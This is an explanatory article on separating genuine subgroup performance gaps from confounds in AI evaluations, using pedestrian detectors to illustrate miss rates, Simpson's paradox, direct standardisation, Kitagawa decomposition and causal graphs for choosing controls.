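# Separating genuine subgroup performance gaps from confounds in AI evaluations

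## What does a performance gap between groups measure?

AI systems often work better for some groups of people than for others. Commercial speech recognisers have made more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, and camera-based pedestrian detectors in cars miss children more often than adults. Researchers look for such differences with a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance on test data separately for each subgroup (people who share an attribute such as age band, gender or skin tone). *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show why an overall score is not enough. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is still 90% accurate.

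The raw gap is the difference between two subgroups' scores with nothing held constant. It is hard to interpret because two subgroups seldom appear in equally difficult images. In a set of street photographs, for example, the children may stand farther from the camera than the adults, or be partly hidden behind parked cars. A detector that struggles with distant and partly hidden people will then miss more children, even if it detects children and adults equally well under the same conditions. Pedestrian detection is a good case for studying this problem because the measurement has only a few steps and a missed detection can lead to someone's death.

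### From a photograph to a miss rate

A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes. Each box marks a place where the detector has found a person and has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The underlying neural network proposes many more boxes than there are people, so a second step reduces their number, and the engineer then sets a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. To test the detector, human annotators draw boxes around the people in the same images, and a program compares the two sets.

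The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an adult's labelled box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size ten pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a detection at the usual threshold of 0.5, but not at a stricter threshold of 0.75. If the detector makes the same ten-pixel error on a child whose box is 25 by 50, the boxes share 750 pixels out of 1,750. The IoU drops to 0.43, and the child counts as missed even at the 0.5 threshold.

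Several predicted boxes may overlap one person, so the program also needs a rule for pairing predicted boxes with labelled ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a common one. The program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident and pairs each with the labelled box it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches 0.5. Each pair is a true positive. A predicted box that matches no labelled person, or matches one already paired, is a false positive, or false alarm. A labelled person left unpaired is a false negative. The miss rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of labelled people. Recall, its complement, is the share of labelled people the detector finds.

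The miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. F2DNet missed 3.6% of the pedestrians when every box counted and 39.5% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. The gap in miss rates between groups also changes with the threshold. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. The difference was 4.6 percentage points with no threshold and 15.7 points with a threshold of 0.75.

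Average precision (AP) also accounts for false alarms. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives. As the confidence threshold falls, a detector finds more people but also draws more boxes around nothing, and AP averages precision over that range. AP50 counts a box as correct from an IoU of 0.5, and AP75 from 0.75. The choice between them can determine whether a gap appears. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared eight detectors on lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in American street images. On average, AP50 was 92.0% for the lighter-skinned group and 91.4% for the darker-skinned group, while AP75 was 67.1% and 55.9%. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 32,000 photographs from Meta, found a milder version of this pattern in recall, with a gap between the lightest and darkest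 skin tones of about 2 points at an IoU of 0.5 and almost 5 points at 0.75. Much of what the stricter measure captures is how tightly the box fits, which matters less to a pedestrian than whether they were detected.

### Gaps in misses, and the trouble with false alarms

Fairness researchers usually call a difference in miss rates the equal opportunity difference, because a system gives two groups equal opportunity when it finds members of both at the same rate. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on four sets of street images and found that on average they missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The raw gap is 20.14 percentage points, and the detectors missed children 1.85 times as often as adults. The sign of the gap varies between papers. Li and colleagues subtract detection rates, so they report this gap as negative, whereas Khoshkdahan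 and colleagues subtract miss rates, so they report the same kind of disadvantage as positive.

The size of a gap also doesn't show how well a system performs on either group. In Li and colleagues' test of eight detectors, CSP had the smallest age gap, 12.7 points, while the older Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8. Ranking the detectors by gap alone would put CSP first, even though it missed 50% of the children and Faster R-CNN missed 26%.

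Nobody can compute the matching gap for false alarms. If a detector draws a box around a lamppost, there is no person whose age or skin tone an annotator could record. Gustafson and colleagues considered assigning false alarms to the group of the person in the photograph, but that works at best when the photograph shows one person, and a street usually has several. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so some apparent false alarms in their images were real people without labels. True negatives, the correct decisions to draw no box, can't be counted either, because a box could go almost anywhere in the empty parts of an image (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*).

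For this reason, most subgroup comparisons in pedestrian detection look only at misses. Computing AP by subgroup requires extra rules, such as the one Wilson and colleagues used to ignore people too small for annotators to classify, so that the detector would not lose points for correctly finding them. Comparing only misses leaves out false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold usually improves every group's miss rate, but the false alarms this adds are not counted for any group.

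### Three questions inside the word "genuine"

Told that a detector misses more children than adults, a sceptic will ask whether the gap is genuine. That could mean any of the following:

- How often does the detector miss people from each group in actual use?
- Would it find two people who differ only in their group equally often in the same scene?
- Is there a shortfall that a better model would remove?

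Researchers do not always say which question they are answering. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) lists defining the problem as one of the core challenges of fairness analysis, and notes that common approaches often conflict because each makes different unstated assumptions about the bias.

To measure performance in actual use, an evaluator should hold nothing constant. If children more often step out from between parked cars, that is part of the danger they face, and removing it from the comparison would understate their risk. The evaluator needs a test set with the same mix of people, hours, distances and obstacles as the streets where the cars will drive. Even Li and colleagues' 20-point gap is only a partial answer by this standard, because they left out the smallest and most hidden pedestrians.

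The same-scene comparison requires photographs of a child and an adult on the same spot, in the same light, at the same moment, and no archive contains such pairs. Pathiraja and colleagues note that weather poses a similar problem, since nobody can photograph the same street with the same pedestrians first in sunshine and then in fog. They used the driving simulator CARLA, where they could vary the fog, the darkness, and a pedestrian's skin tone or body size. With real photographs, an evaluator can only approximate the pair by comparing both subgroups under the same mix of stated conditions, which gives an adjusted gap. Deciding which conditions to equalise takes care, since some are confounders, which affect both who appears in an image and how hard it is, while others are mediators, such as a child's smaller body, through which group membership affects performance.

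The question about a better model has the most developed theory. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 splits into three differences:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

B is bias, the error that occurs because the chosen kind of model cannot fit the group well. V is variance, the error that comes from learning from one particular limited training sample. N is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it receives. A more suitable model reduces bias, and more training data reduces variance. Neither reduces noise, which falls only if the developers collect more information about each case. If the two groups differ in noise, the only other way to close the gap is to make predictions worse than they need to be. Chen and colleagues studied predictions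 of income, hospital deaths and book ratings, but the idea also applies to pedestrian detection. At night, a child forty metres away may fill so few pixels that nothing in the image distinguishes the child from a bollard, and then only a sharper camera or another sensor will help.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that even the best possible model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome generally scores differently across groups whose data differ. For example, its scores differ when the link between inputs and outcome is the same in both groups but one group has more hard cases. So a raw gap alone is not evidence that the model could do better for either group. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) makes a similar distinction between disparity inherent in the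 data and disparity that remains because the developer has not yet found the best fair model.

In practice, it is much easier to show that a shortfall can be removed than that it can't. Noise is hard to estimate, but it is the same for every model given the same inputs, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two models. Faster R-CNN's results show that about half of CSP's misses among children were avoidable, but not how many of Faster R-CNN's own misses a better detector would avoid.

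### One street, three answers

Suppose 1,000 children and 1,000 adults walk past a camera on a street near a school. The detector misses 40% of people partly hidden by parked cars and 5% of people in the open, and these rates are the same for children and adults. Most of the children walk behind the cars, while most of the adults walk in the open.

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Behind parked cars | 800 | 200 |
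| In the open | 200 | 800 |
| Missed behind cars (40%) | 320 | 80 |
| Missed in the open (5%) | 10 | 40 |
| Missed in total | 330 (33%) | 120 (12%) |

In actual use the gap is 21 points, and a parent on that street has every reason to care about it. In the same scene the gap is zero, since a child and an adult behind the same car have the same chance of detection. As for a better model, suppose the developers train a new detector on more half-hidden people and it misses only 10% of those behind cars. It then misses 9% of the children and 6% of the adults, so most of the shortfall was removable, although the old detector had treated the two groups identically in every scene. Had the cars hidden the children completely, no detector working from that camera could have helped, and the remedy would have been a lower speed limit or a ban on parking. (Other mixtures of conditions can hide a gap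 or even reverse it, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.)

### Choosing the goal of an evaluation

Barocas and colleagues put the goal first among an evaluator's choices. Some evaluations aim to show whether a gap exists, and they give the example of the American Civil Liberties Union's test of Amazon's face recognition service. Others look for a gap's causes, and here their example is a study of why speech recognisers had higher error rates for Black people. The researchers in that study had Black and white speakers say the same words, which allowed them to trace the gap to the part of the system that models sound. An evaluator must also choose between studying gaps that particular people experienced in the past and gaps that people may experience in general. Past gaps are usually easier to study.

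Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory evaluation, which resembles a scientific experiment, the evaluator states a hypothesis and accounts for every factor that can affect performance, including the surroundings and people's behaviour. An exploratory evaluation finds patterns that deserve a stricter test later. In their view, most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory. The 20-point gap between children and adults is also an exploratory finding, because it gives strong reason to investigate further but does not isolate the effect of age.

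They describe three ways of dealing with the other factors:

- The evaluator can build a test set that mirrors the people and conditions of actual use. This is comparatively easy, but accidental correlations stay in the data.
- The evaluator can hold a factor constant, for instance by testing only in good light. That may hide a real gap, because poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin.
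- The evaluator can cover a range of values for each factor and report every combination. This gives the most conclusive results and needs the most data.

When an evaluation doesn't account for other differences between groups, the cause of a performance gap can be unclear. In a face recognition test by the US standards agency NIST, systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. According to NIST's report, the cause may have been the time between the two photographs.

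In pedestrian images, the main possible confounds are size, occlusion, lighting, label quality and small samples. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes, so an age gap may be partly a size gap. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones, but the hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average. Miss rates in Li and colleagues' images roughly doubled at night, from 17% by day for both men and women to 33% for men and 37% for women. Labels can also be unreliable. When Wilson and colleagues tried to record the skin tone of very small figures, even the same annotator labeled the same figure differently on different occasions. After they dropped those figures, their validation images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, but they estimated that confirming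 a five-point gap in AP would take about 12,000 and 4,000.

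## How can pooling the data create, hide or reverse a gap?

On the street near the school, the detector found children as often as adults, both behind the cars and in the open. The 21-point gap appeared only when people from both places were combined into one total. Statisticians call this pooling. Because of the way averages work, pooling can create a gap, as it did here, or hide or reverse one.

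### A miss rate is a weighted average

A stratum is a slice of the test data in which some condition is the same, such as all the images taken at night. If every person falls into exactly one stratum, a group's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates in the strata, weighted by the share of the group in each:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of the group in the stratum) × (the group's miss rate in the stratum)

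Σ means a sum over all the strata. Each group has its own weights, so two groups' overall miss rates can differ because their miss rates within strata differ, because their weights differ, or for both reasons. The overall figures alone don't show which.

Take an invented test with 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, some near the camera and some far away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
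| Near | 900 | 300 |
| Far | 100 | 700 |
| Missed, near | 54 (6%) | 15 (5%) |
| Missed, far | 40 (40%) | 245 (35%) |
| Missed in total | 94 (9.4%) | 260 (26.0%) |

The sum is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 40% = 9.4% for group A and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 35% = 26.0% for group B. The detector does slightly better on group B at both distances, yet overall it misses B's members almost three times as often. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would report a 16.6-point disadvantage for group B.

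Pooling data can create, hide or reverse a gap between groups, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The overall share was higher in Italy because a larger share of its cases were in age groups with high death rates.

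### Giving both groups the same mix

The usual remedy is direct standardisation. The evaluator chooses one mix of conditions and calculates what each group's overall miss rate would be under that mix, keeping the group's own miss rate in each condition. Demographers use the method to compare death rates between populations with different age structures.

In the invented test, 1,200 of the 2,000 people are near and 800 are far, so a natural choice of weights is 60% near and 40% far. Group A's standardised miss rate is then 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 40% = 19.6%, and group B's is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17.0%. The adjusted gap, B minus A, is −2.6 points, so the detector misses B less often.

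The size of that gap depends on the mix of distances, because B's advantage is one point at close range and five points at long range. The gap is −1.4 points with A's mix of 90% near and −3.8 with B's mix of 30% near. Each figure is correct for a street with that mix, so a report of an adjusted gap should state the mix it uses. No mix can change the sign here, since B does better in both strata. If A did better near the camera and B did better far away, the choice of mix would decide which group appeared to do better, and it would be more honest to report the two strata separately.

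### Splitting the gap into two parts

Standardisation gives the gap that remains under a common mix. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the whole raw gap between the mix and the rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formula, which in terms of miss rates is:

gap = Σ (average miss rate in the stratum) × (difference in shares) + Σ (average share in the stratum) × (difference in miss rates)

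Each average is the simple average of the two groups' figures, and each difference is B minus A. The first sum, the composition part, comes from the groups' different mixes of strata. The second, the rate part, comes from different miss rates within the same stratum.

| | Composition part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 5.5% × (−60 points) = −3.3 | 60% × (−1 point) = −0.6 |
| Far | 37.5% × (+60 points) = +22.5 | 40% × (−5 points) = −2.0 |
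| Total | +19.2 | −2.6 |

The two totals add up to the raw gap of 16.6 points. The composition part is larger than the raw gap because B's small advantage within the strata offsets some of the composition part. It can therefore be misleading to say that the mix "explains" a percentage of a gap, since the figure here would be 116%.

Using averages is a convention. If the evaluator takes A as the reference instead, the difference in mix accounts for +20.4 points and the difference in rates for −1.4. The remaining −2.4 points exist only because both differ at once. Kitagawa's three-component version reports this interaction separately, while the two-component version divides it equally between mix and rates.

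In 1973, economists developed a more general, regression-based form of the method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. Kitagawa's version needs only the shares and the rates, not the individual records, so a reader can often apply it to a published table.

The rate part does not prove how the detector treats each group. If the far members of group A were also behind parked cars more often, a split by both distance and occlusion would give a different answer. The composition part has a firmer meaning. It is the amount by which the different mix of near and far people changes the total.

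### What a reversal requires

Pooling can fully reverse a gap only if the group that does better within each stratum is concentrated in the harder stratum. If both groups have the same mix of strata, no reversal is possible. If near and far people were equally easy to find, B's larger share of far people wouldn't matter.

For pooling to reverse the gap, the groups' ranges of stratum miss rates must also overlap. A group's overall miss rate always lies between its lowest and highest stratum rates, here 6% and 40% for A and 5% and 35% for B. If the detector missed at most 5% of B and at least 6% of A in every stratum, no mix of strata could make B look worse.

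A modest imbalance can reverse a gap. With 10% of A's members far away, B's overall miss rate passes A's once about 15% of B's members are far away. The detector misses far people about seven times as often as near ones, and that difference is much bigger than B's advantage at either distance. In pedestrian detection, differences in difficulty are often larger than differences between groups. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* missed largely hidden pedestrians at nine times the rate of fully visible ones, while many reported gaps between groups are only a few percentage points.

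Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, who found that a reversal should occur in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. However, evaluators can divide their data in many ways, which gives reversals more chances to appear. Pooling can also mislead without reversing a gap, by doubling it or shrinking it to nothing.

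Pooling can change the odds ratio even when both groups have the same mix of strata. The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a miss, which are the number of people missed divided by the number found. Sander Greenland constructed an example in which the odds ratio is the same in every stratum but half as large in the pooled data. A change in the odds ratio after adjustment therefore isn't by itself evidence of confounding. Differences and ratios of miss rates do not have this problem.

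### Admissions at Berkeley

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) gives the best-known example, from 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which was 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced. Departments were mainly responsible for admissions decisions, so Bickel and his colleagues looked for the departments that had caused the gap. Of the 85 they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men.

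The explanation was that women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English but 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted department by department and found that the university had admitted about 60 more than that. According to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), a refsmmat report blog post on the history of the case, nobody sued the university for discrimination, though many later accounts say someone did, and an associate dean was only worried that someone might.

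The case is less tidy than its reputation. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook extract that shares the article's title, give figures for the six largest departments, which work out as follows:

| Department | All applicants | Women's share of applicants | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
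| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 4,526 | 41% | 45% | 30% |

Women did better in four departments and slightly worse in two, so the gap did not reverse in every department. Standardising both sexes to the combined mix of applicants across departments clearly removes the fifteen-point gap against women, giving admission rates of about 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied.

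Bickel and colleagues also pointed out a problem with splitting the data. The department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000. But they had examined 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would look that extreme by chance was about 57 in 1,000. An evaluator who divides a test set by distance, lighting, weather and occlusion faces the same problem, and with enough strata will find a striking gap in one of them by chance.

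The conclusion rests on the stated assumption that the men and women who applied to each department were equally qualified. If the women were better qualified on average, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

### A gap that appears at night

Li and colleagues' comparison of men and women shows how pooling can hide a gap. These are the average miss rates of their eight detectors:

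| | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 17.24% | 17.32% | 0.09 |
| Night | 33.20% | 36.57% | 3.37 |
| All images | 20.32% | 21.52% | 1.19 |

Pooling day and night data hides a gap between men and women. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. By day, the detectors treated men and women alike, and the overall gap of 1.19 points is not statistically significant.

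In this table, the daytime images dilute the night-time gap but do not reverse it. The miss rates imply that about 19% of the men and 22% of the women were in night images. By Kitagawa's method, about 0.4 points of the overall gap come from women's slightly larger share of the night images and about 0.8 points from different miss rates under the same light, almost all of it at night. The overall gap of 1.19 points therefore depends on the mixture, which here is about four daytime pedestrians for each one at night. An equal mixture would give a gap of 1.7 points, and the relevant figure for a vehicle that drives only after dark is 3.4 points.

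It is harder to say that darkness causes the gap. Two of the four image sets, CityPersons and EuroCity-Day, contain only daytime images, and EuroCity-Night contains only night images. By the published counts, roughly four-fifths of the night-time pedestrians with a gender label come from EuroCity-Night. Comparing day with night therefore also largely means comparing EuroCity-Night with the other datasets, which may differ in their streets and in how far people stood from the camera.

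EuroCity-Day and EuroCity-Night belong to the same collection from seven European cities, so comparing them avoids mixing datasets. In the daytime images, one of the eight detectors had a significant gender gap. In the night images, seven did, and all seven missed women more often. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from combining different datasets. Men and women in the night images may still have differed in other ways, such as darker clothing or greater distance, which Li and colleagues did not hold constant in this comparison.

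Their weather results resemble Simpson's paradox, but the comparison leaves out much of the data. The detectors missed 16.41% of women and 16.72% of men in dry conditions, and 25.65% of women and 27.85% of men in rain. They missed women less often than men in both conditions, but more often overall. The annotators could not tell the weather in 1,856 of the 5,933 images with labelled pedestrians, and left those images out of the comparison. Many of them were probably night images, where rain is hard to see and where the detectors missed women more often than men. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata only when every person is in one of the strata, so the omitted images could explain the reversal.

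Pooling can hide losses in fairness in language models too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute, such as gender, makes it less fair about others. It found no such spillover across all contexts combined, but in ambiguous contexts alone, fairness became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

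### Why the numbers cannot choose between the tables

The split table was the right one in the examples above, but *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows that the pooled table can be the right one even when the numbers are the same.

A drug can seem to help patients overall but seem to harm them in each of two subgroups. If the subgroups are men and women, and one sex both takes the drug more often and recovers more often anyway, the results split by sex are right, because sex influenced who took the drug and the drug did not influence anyone's sex. If the subgroups are instead patients with high and low blood pressure, measured after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, the pooled results are right, because comparing only patients with the same blood pressure removes part of the drug's effect. The counts could be identical in both cases, so no statistical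 test can tell them apart without knowing what caused what.

Splitting the data more finely doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to the truth. Pearl gives an example in which students who smoke get higher grades than students who don't. Among students of the same age, smokers get lower grades, but among students of the same age and parental income, they get higher grades again. He also describes a simulated case in which the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the split data as the analyst adds one variable after another.

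Pearl thinks that reversals surprise people because they read the figures causally. He proves that a drug that helps both men and women must help people in general, as long as taking it does not change the proportions of men and women. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the surprise can occur with no causes involved. If big marbles are red more often than small ones in each of two bags, most people would be surprised to find the opposite after both bags were poured into one box. An evaluator can leave this dispute about psychology open. Whichever side is right, choosing between the pooled and subgroup tables for a causal question requires knowing how the data arose.

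In the invented pedestrian test, too, the right gap to use depends on why most of group B is in the harder row. Suppose the photographs of group B happen to come from wider roads, where everyone is farther from the camera. Being in group B then doesn't cause the greater distance, and the gap of −2.6 points is the better estimate of how differently the detector would treat a person from each group in the same scene. Now suppose instead that the counts are the same but everyone stands at the same distance, the rows separate tall figures from short ones, and group B consists of children. Most of group B is now in the harder row because they are children. Comparing only figures of equal height would remove much of what makes children hard to detect, so the 16.6-point gap shows how much more often the detector misses a person because that person is a child.

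## Which conditions should be held constant?

In the invented test, the right gap to use depended on whether group B's photographs came from wider roads or group B consisted of children. An evaluator can draw such assumptions as a causal graph and use it to work out which conditions to equalise. Pearl (1995) set out the method in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*.

### Arrows and paths

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects directly. The arrow "time of day → lighting" means that the lighting would change if the hour did. Each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus random influences omitted from the graph, and the analyst doesn't need to know the function's form. The arrows cannot form a loop. The strongest assumptions are the missing arrows, because omitting an arrow rules out any direct effect, while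 drawing one allows for an effect of any size, even a negligible one.

A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path makes the variables at its ends vary together, and a closed path does not. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe the three patterns that make up every path:

- Mediator (A → M → B). Being a child makes a person shorter, and a shorter person fills fewer pixels. The path is open, and holding body height constant closes it.
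- Confounder (A ← C → B). A street beside a school brings more children into the photographs, and its parked cars hide whoever walks there. Children and obstacles then occur together although neither causes the other. Holding the street constant closes the path.
- Collider (A → K ← B). A path through a collider is closed to begin with, and holding K constant opens it.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these, and Cinelli and colleagues illustrate them with a puzzle from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses and smoking looks protective. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition all lower birth weight. A light baby whose mother doesn't smoke is therefore more likely than a smoker's light baby to have a birth defect or malnutrition, which also raise the risk of death.

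Researchers can unintentionally hold a collider constant. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this happens when the supposed cause and the outcome, or variables correlated with them, affect who enters the sample. One example is a miss rate that counts only people with a usable label.

### The back-door criterion

To estimate the whole effect of X on Y, an analyst has to close the paths that link them without causation and leave the causal paths open. Paths that begin with an arrow into X are called back-door paths. Pearl's criterion says that a set of variables Z is enough to adjust for if it meets two conditions:

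1. No variable in Z is a descendant of X, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from X to it.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

Z blocks a path if it includes a mediator or confounder on that path. It also blocks the path if there is a collider on it and Z includes neither the collider nor any of its descendants. When Z meets both conditions, the effect of X on Y follows from observed data:

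pr(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ pr(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) × pr(Z = z)

The sum runs over every value z. do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, as an experimenter would, instead of selecting the cases where X happened to be x. If X is the group, Y is a miss and Z is the set of conditions, the right-hand side is direct standardisation, weighted by the mix of conditions in both groups combined. This calculation gave −2.6 points in the invented test. If the criterion is met, that number is also the effect of group.

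Cinelli and colleagues warn that more controls are not always better. Controlling for a mediator, or for something the mediator causes, removes part of the effect under study. Controlling for a variable that affects detection but has no link to group, such as the make of the camera, adds no bias and can make the estimate more precise. Software can list the valid sets of controls for any causal graph, but only someone who knows how the data arose can draw the graph.

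### A graph for pedestrian detection

In the graph below, "group" is the subgroup of the person in the photograph, and the outcome is whether the detector finds that person.

| Cause | Direct effects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time of day | Group | More children walk past a school at eight in the morning |
| Place and time of day | Distance, occlusion, contrast, clothing | Wide roads put people farther away, parked cars hide them, darkness lowers contrast and winter brings out dark coats |
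| Group | Body height, clothing, contrast | Children are shorter, groups may dress differently, and skin tone changes how far a face stands out |
| Distance | Box height, occlusion | Distant people look smaller and have more objects in front of them |
| Body height | Box height, occlusion | A car that hides an adult to the chest can hide a child completely |
| Clothing | Contrast | A dark coat blends into a dark street |
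| Box height, occlusion, contrast | Usable label, detection | Annotators and detectors both struggle with small, hidden or faint figures |
| Group | Detection | Anything else, such as body proportions that were rare in the training images |

Only place and time of day have an arrow into group, so every back-door path goes through one of them, and holding both constant satisfies the back-door criterion without any other control. An evaluator who doesn't know the street or the hour can still remove some of the confounding by holding distance constant. Distance is not a common cause of group and detection, but controlling for it closes the path group ← place → distance → box height → detection. The paths through lighting and obstacles stay open.

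What holding a variable constant achieves depends on which question the evaluator is asking.

| Held constant | How often does the detector miss each group in actual use? | Would it find two people who differ only in group equally often in the same scene? | Would a better model remove the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time of day | Leaves out the danger of dark or crowded streets | Necessary | Makes the streets comparable but not the detail on each person |
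| Distance | Leaves out the danger of being far away | Necessary if the groups stand at different distances | Equalises part of the detail |
| Body height | Leaves out a danger that children carry everywhere | Removes part of being a child | Equalises more of the detail |
| Clothing | Leaves out the danger of dark coats | Depends on whether clothing counts as part of the group | Can hide errors on clothes that were rare in training |
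| Box height | Leaves out the danger of appearing small | Removes distance and body height together | Equalises pixels, so a remaining gap points to the model |
| Occlusion | Leaves out the danger of obstacles | Removes some of the effect of body height | Equalises the visible body, so a remaining gap points to the model |
| Contrast | Leaves out the danger of darkness | Removes some of the effect of skin tone | Equalises visibility, so a remaining gap points to the model |
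| Usable label | Leaves out the people who are hardest to see | Can create or hide a gap | Leaves out the cases with the most noise |

For the same-scene comparison, the evaluator should keep the surroundings the same and let the person's own features vary. Both people should be behind the same parked car, even though it hides more of the child, and under the same street lamp, even though one face reflects less of its light. Datasets often record an effect of the surroundings, such as the percentage of the body that is hidden, but not the car that hides it. Matching on that percentage removes some of the child's disadvantage from the comparison.

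Asking whether a better model would narrow the gap calls for nearly the opposite choice. Noise depends on how much information the image contains, so the evaluator compares figures that are equally visible and have the same number of pixels. A gap that remains suggests that the detector has learned one group less well. If the gap disappears, the model may still be the cause. On the street near the school, the old detector treated children and adults behind the cars identically, yet a better detector removed most of the gap.

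Pfohl and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the link between inputs and outcome is the same in every group, any model that does not receive group membership as an input will perform equally well across groups once the evaluator equalises the inputs, however bad the model is. A pedestrian detector, for example, receives only the image, so it gives identical results for identical images. An evaluator who adds controls until the images match in every respect will therefore always find a gap of zero.

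### Why box height is a special problem

Box height is the most commonly available control, and it fits all three patterns. In a simple camera model, a person's height in pixels is the focal length times their actual height, divided by their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall standing 20 metres away is 60 pixels high. An adult 1.7 metres tall at the same distance is 85 pixels high, and would have to stand about 28 metres away to appear 60 pixels high.

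Box height is a mediator because children are shorter than adults, which makes their boxes shorter. It also lies on the back-door path through place and distance, so controlling for it removes some confounding. But it is a collider too, because distance and body height both affect it. Among figures 60 pixels high, the children tend to be nearer to the camera than the adults. If distance also affects detection in another way, for instance because more objects stand in front of distant people, matching on box height gives children an advantage that they do not have on the street.

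The back-door criterion excludes box height for the first of these reasons, since it is a descendant of group. Distance is not a descendant of group in this graph, and a test set recorded with a laser scanner usually includes it. With ordinary photographs, the evaluator may have only the boxes. Comparing children and adults whose boxes are the same height then helps show whether the detector handles children's shapes less well, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would miss a child standing where an adult stood.

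Place can also be either a confounder or a mediator, depending on when the imagined difference between groups begins. According to the review *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race on health, because it reflects earlier history, while adult socioeconomic position may be one of the ways race affects health. Similarly, if the question is whether the detector would have found the person in this photograph had they belonged to another group, the street is already fixed and acts as a confounder. If the question is how belonging to a group affects a person's risk over a lifetime, segregated housing is part of that effect, so the street is a mediator.

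### Who crosses where, and when

The graph has no arrow from group to distance, which assumes that people of different groups on the same street at the same hour stand equally far from the camera on average. A study in Austin, Texas, gives reason to doubt assumptions like this. For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed two intersections with traffic lights for more than 1,000 hours between April and June 2024. Research assistants coded 20,995 crossings by hand for each person's apparent gender, age and skin tone. The researchers dropped crossings with missing or "unknown" entries, leaving 17,251.

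In 8.1% of these, the pedestrian crossed against the signal or outside the permitted place. The rate was 9.1% for men and 6.2% for women. It was 11.5% for Black pedestrians, 8.2% for white pedestrians and 5.8% for a middle category that the researchers label Brown. The rate was 19.6% at night and 5.5% in the afternoon. With the other recorded factors held constant, men were 57% more likely than women to break the rules. Black pedestrians were 50% more likely than white ones, and Brown pedestrians 13% less likely.

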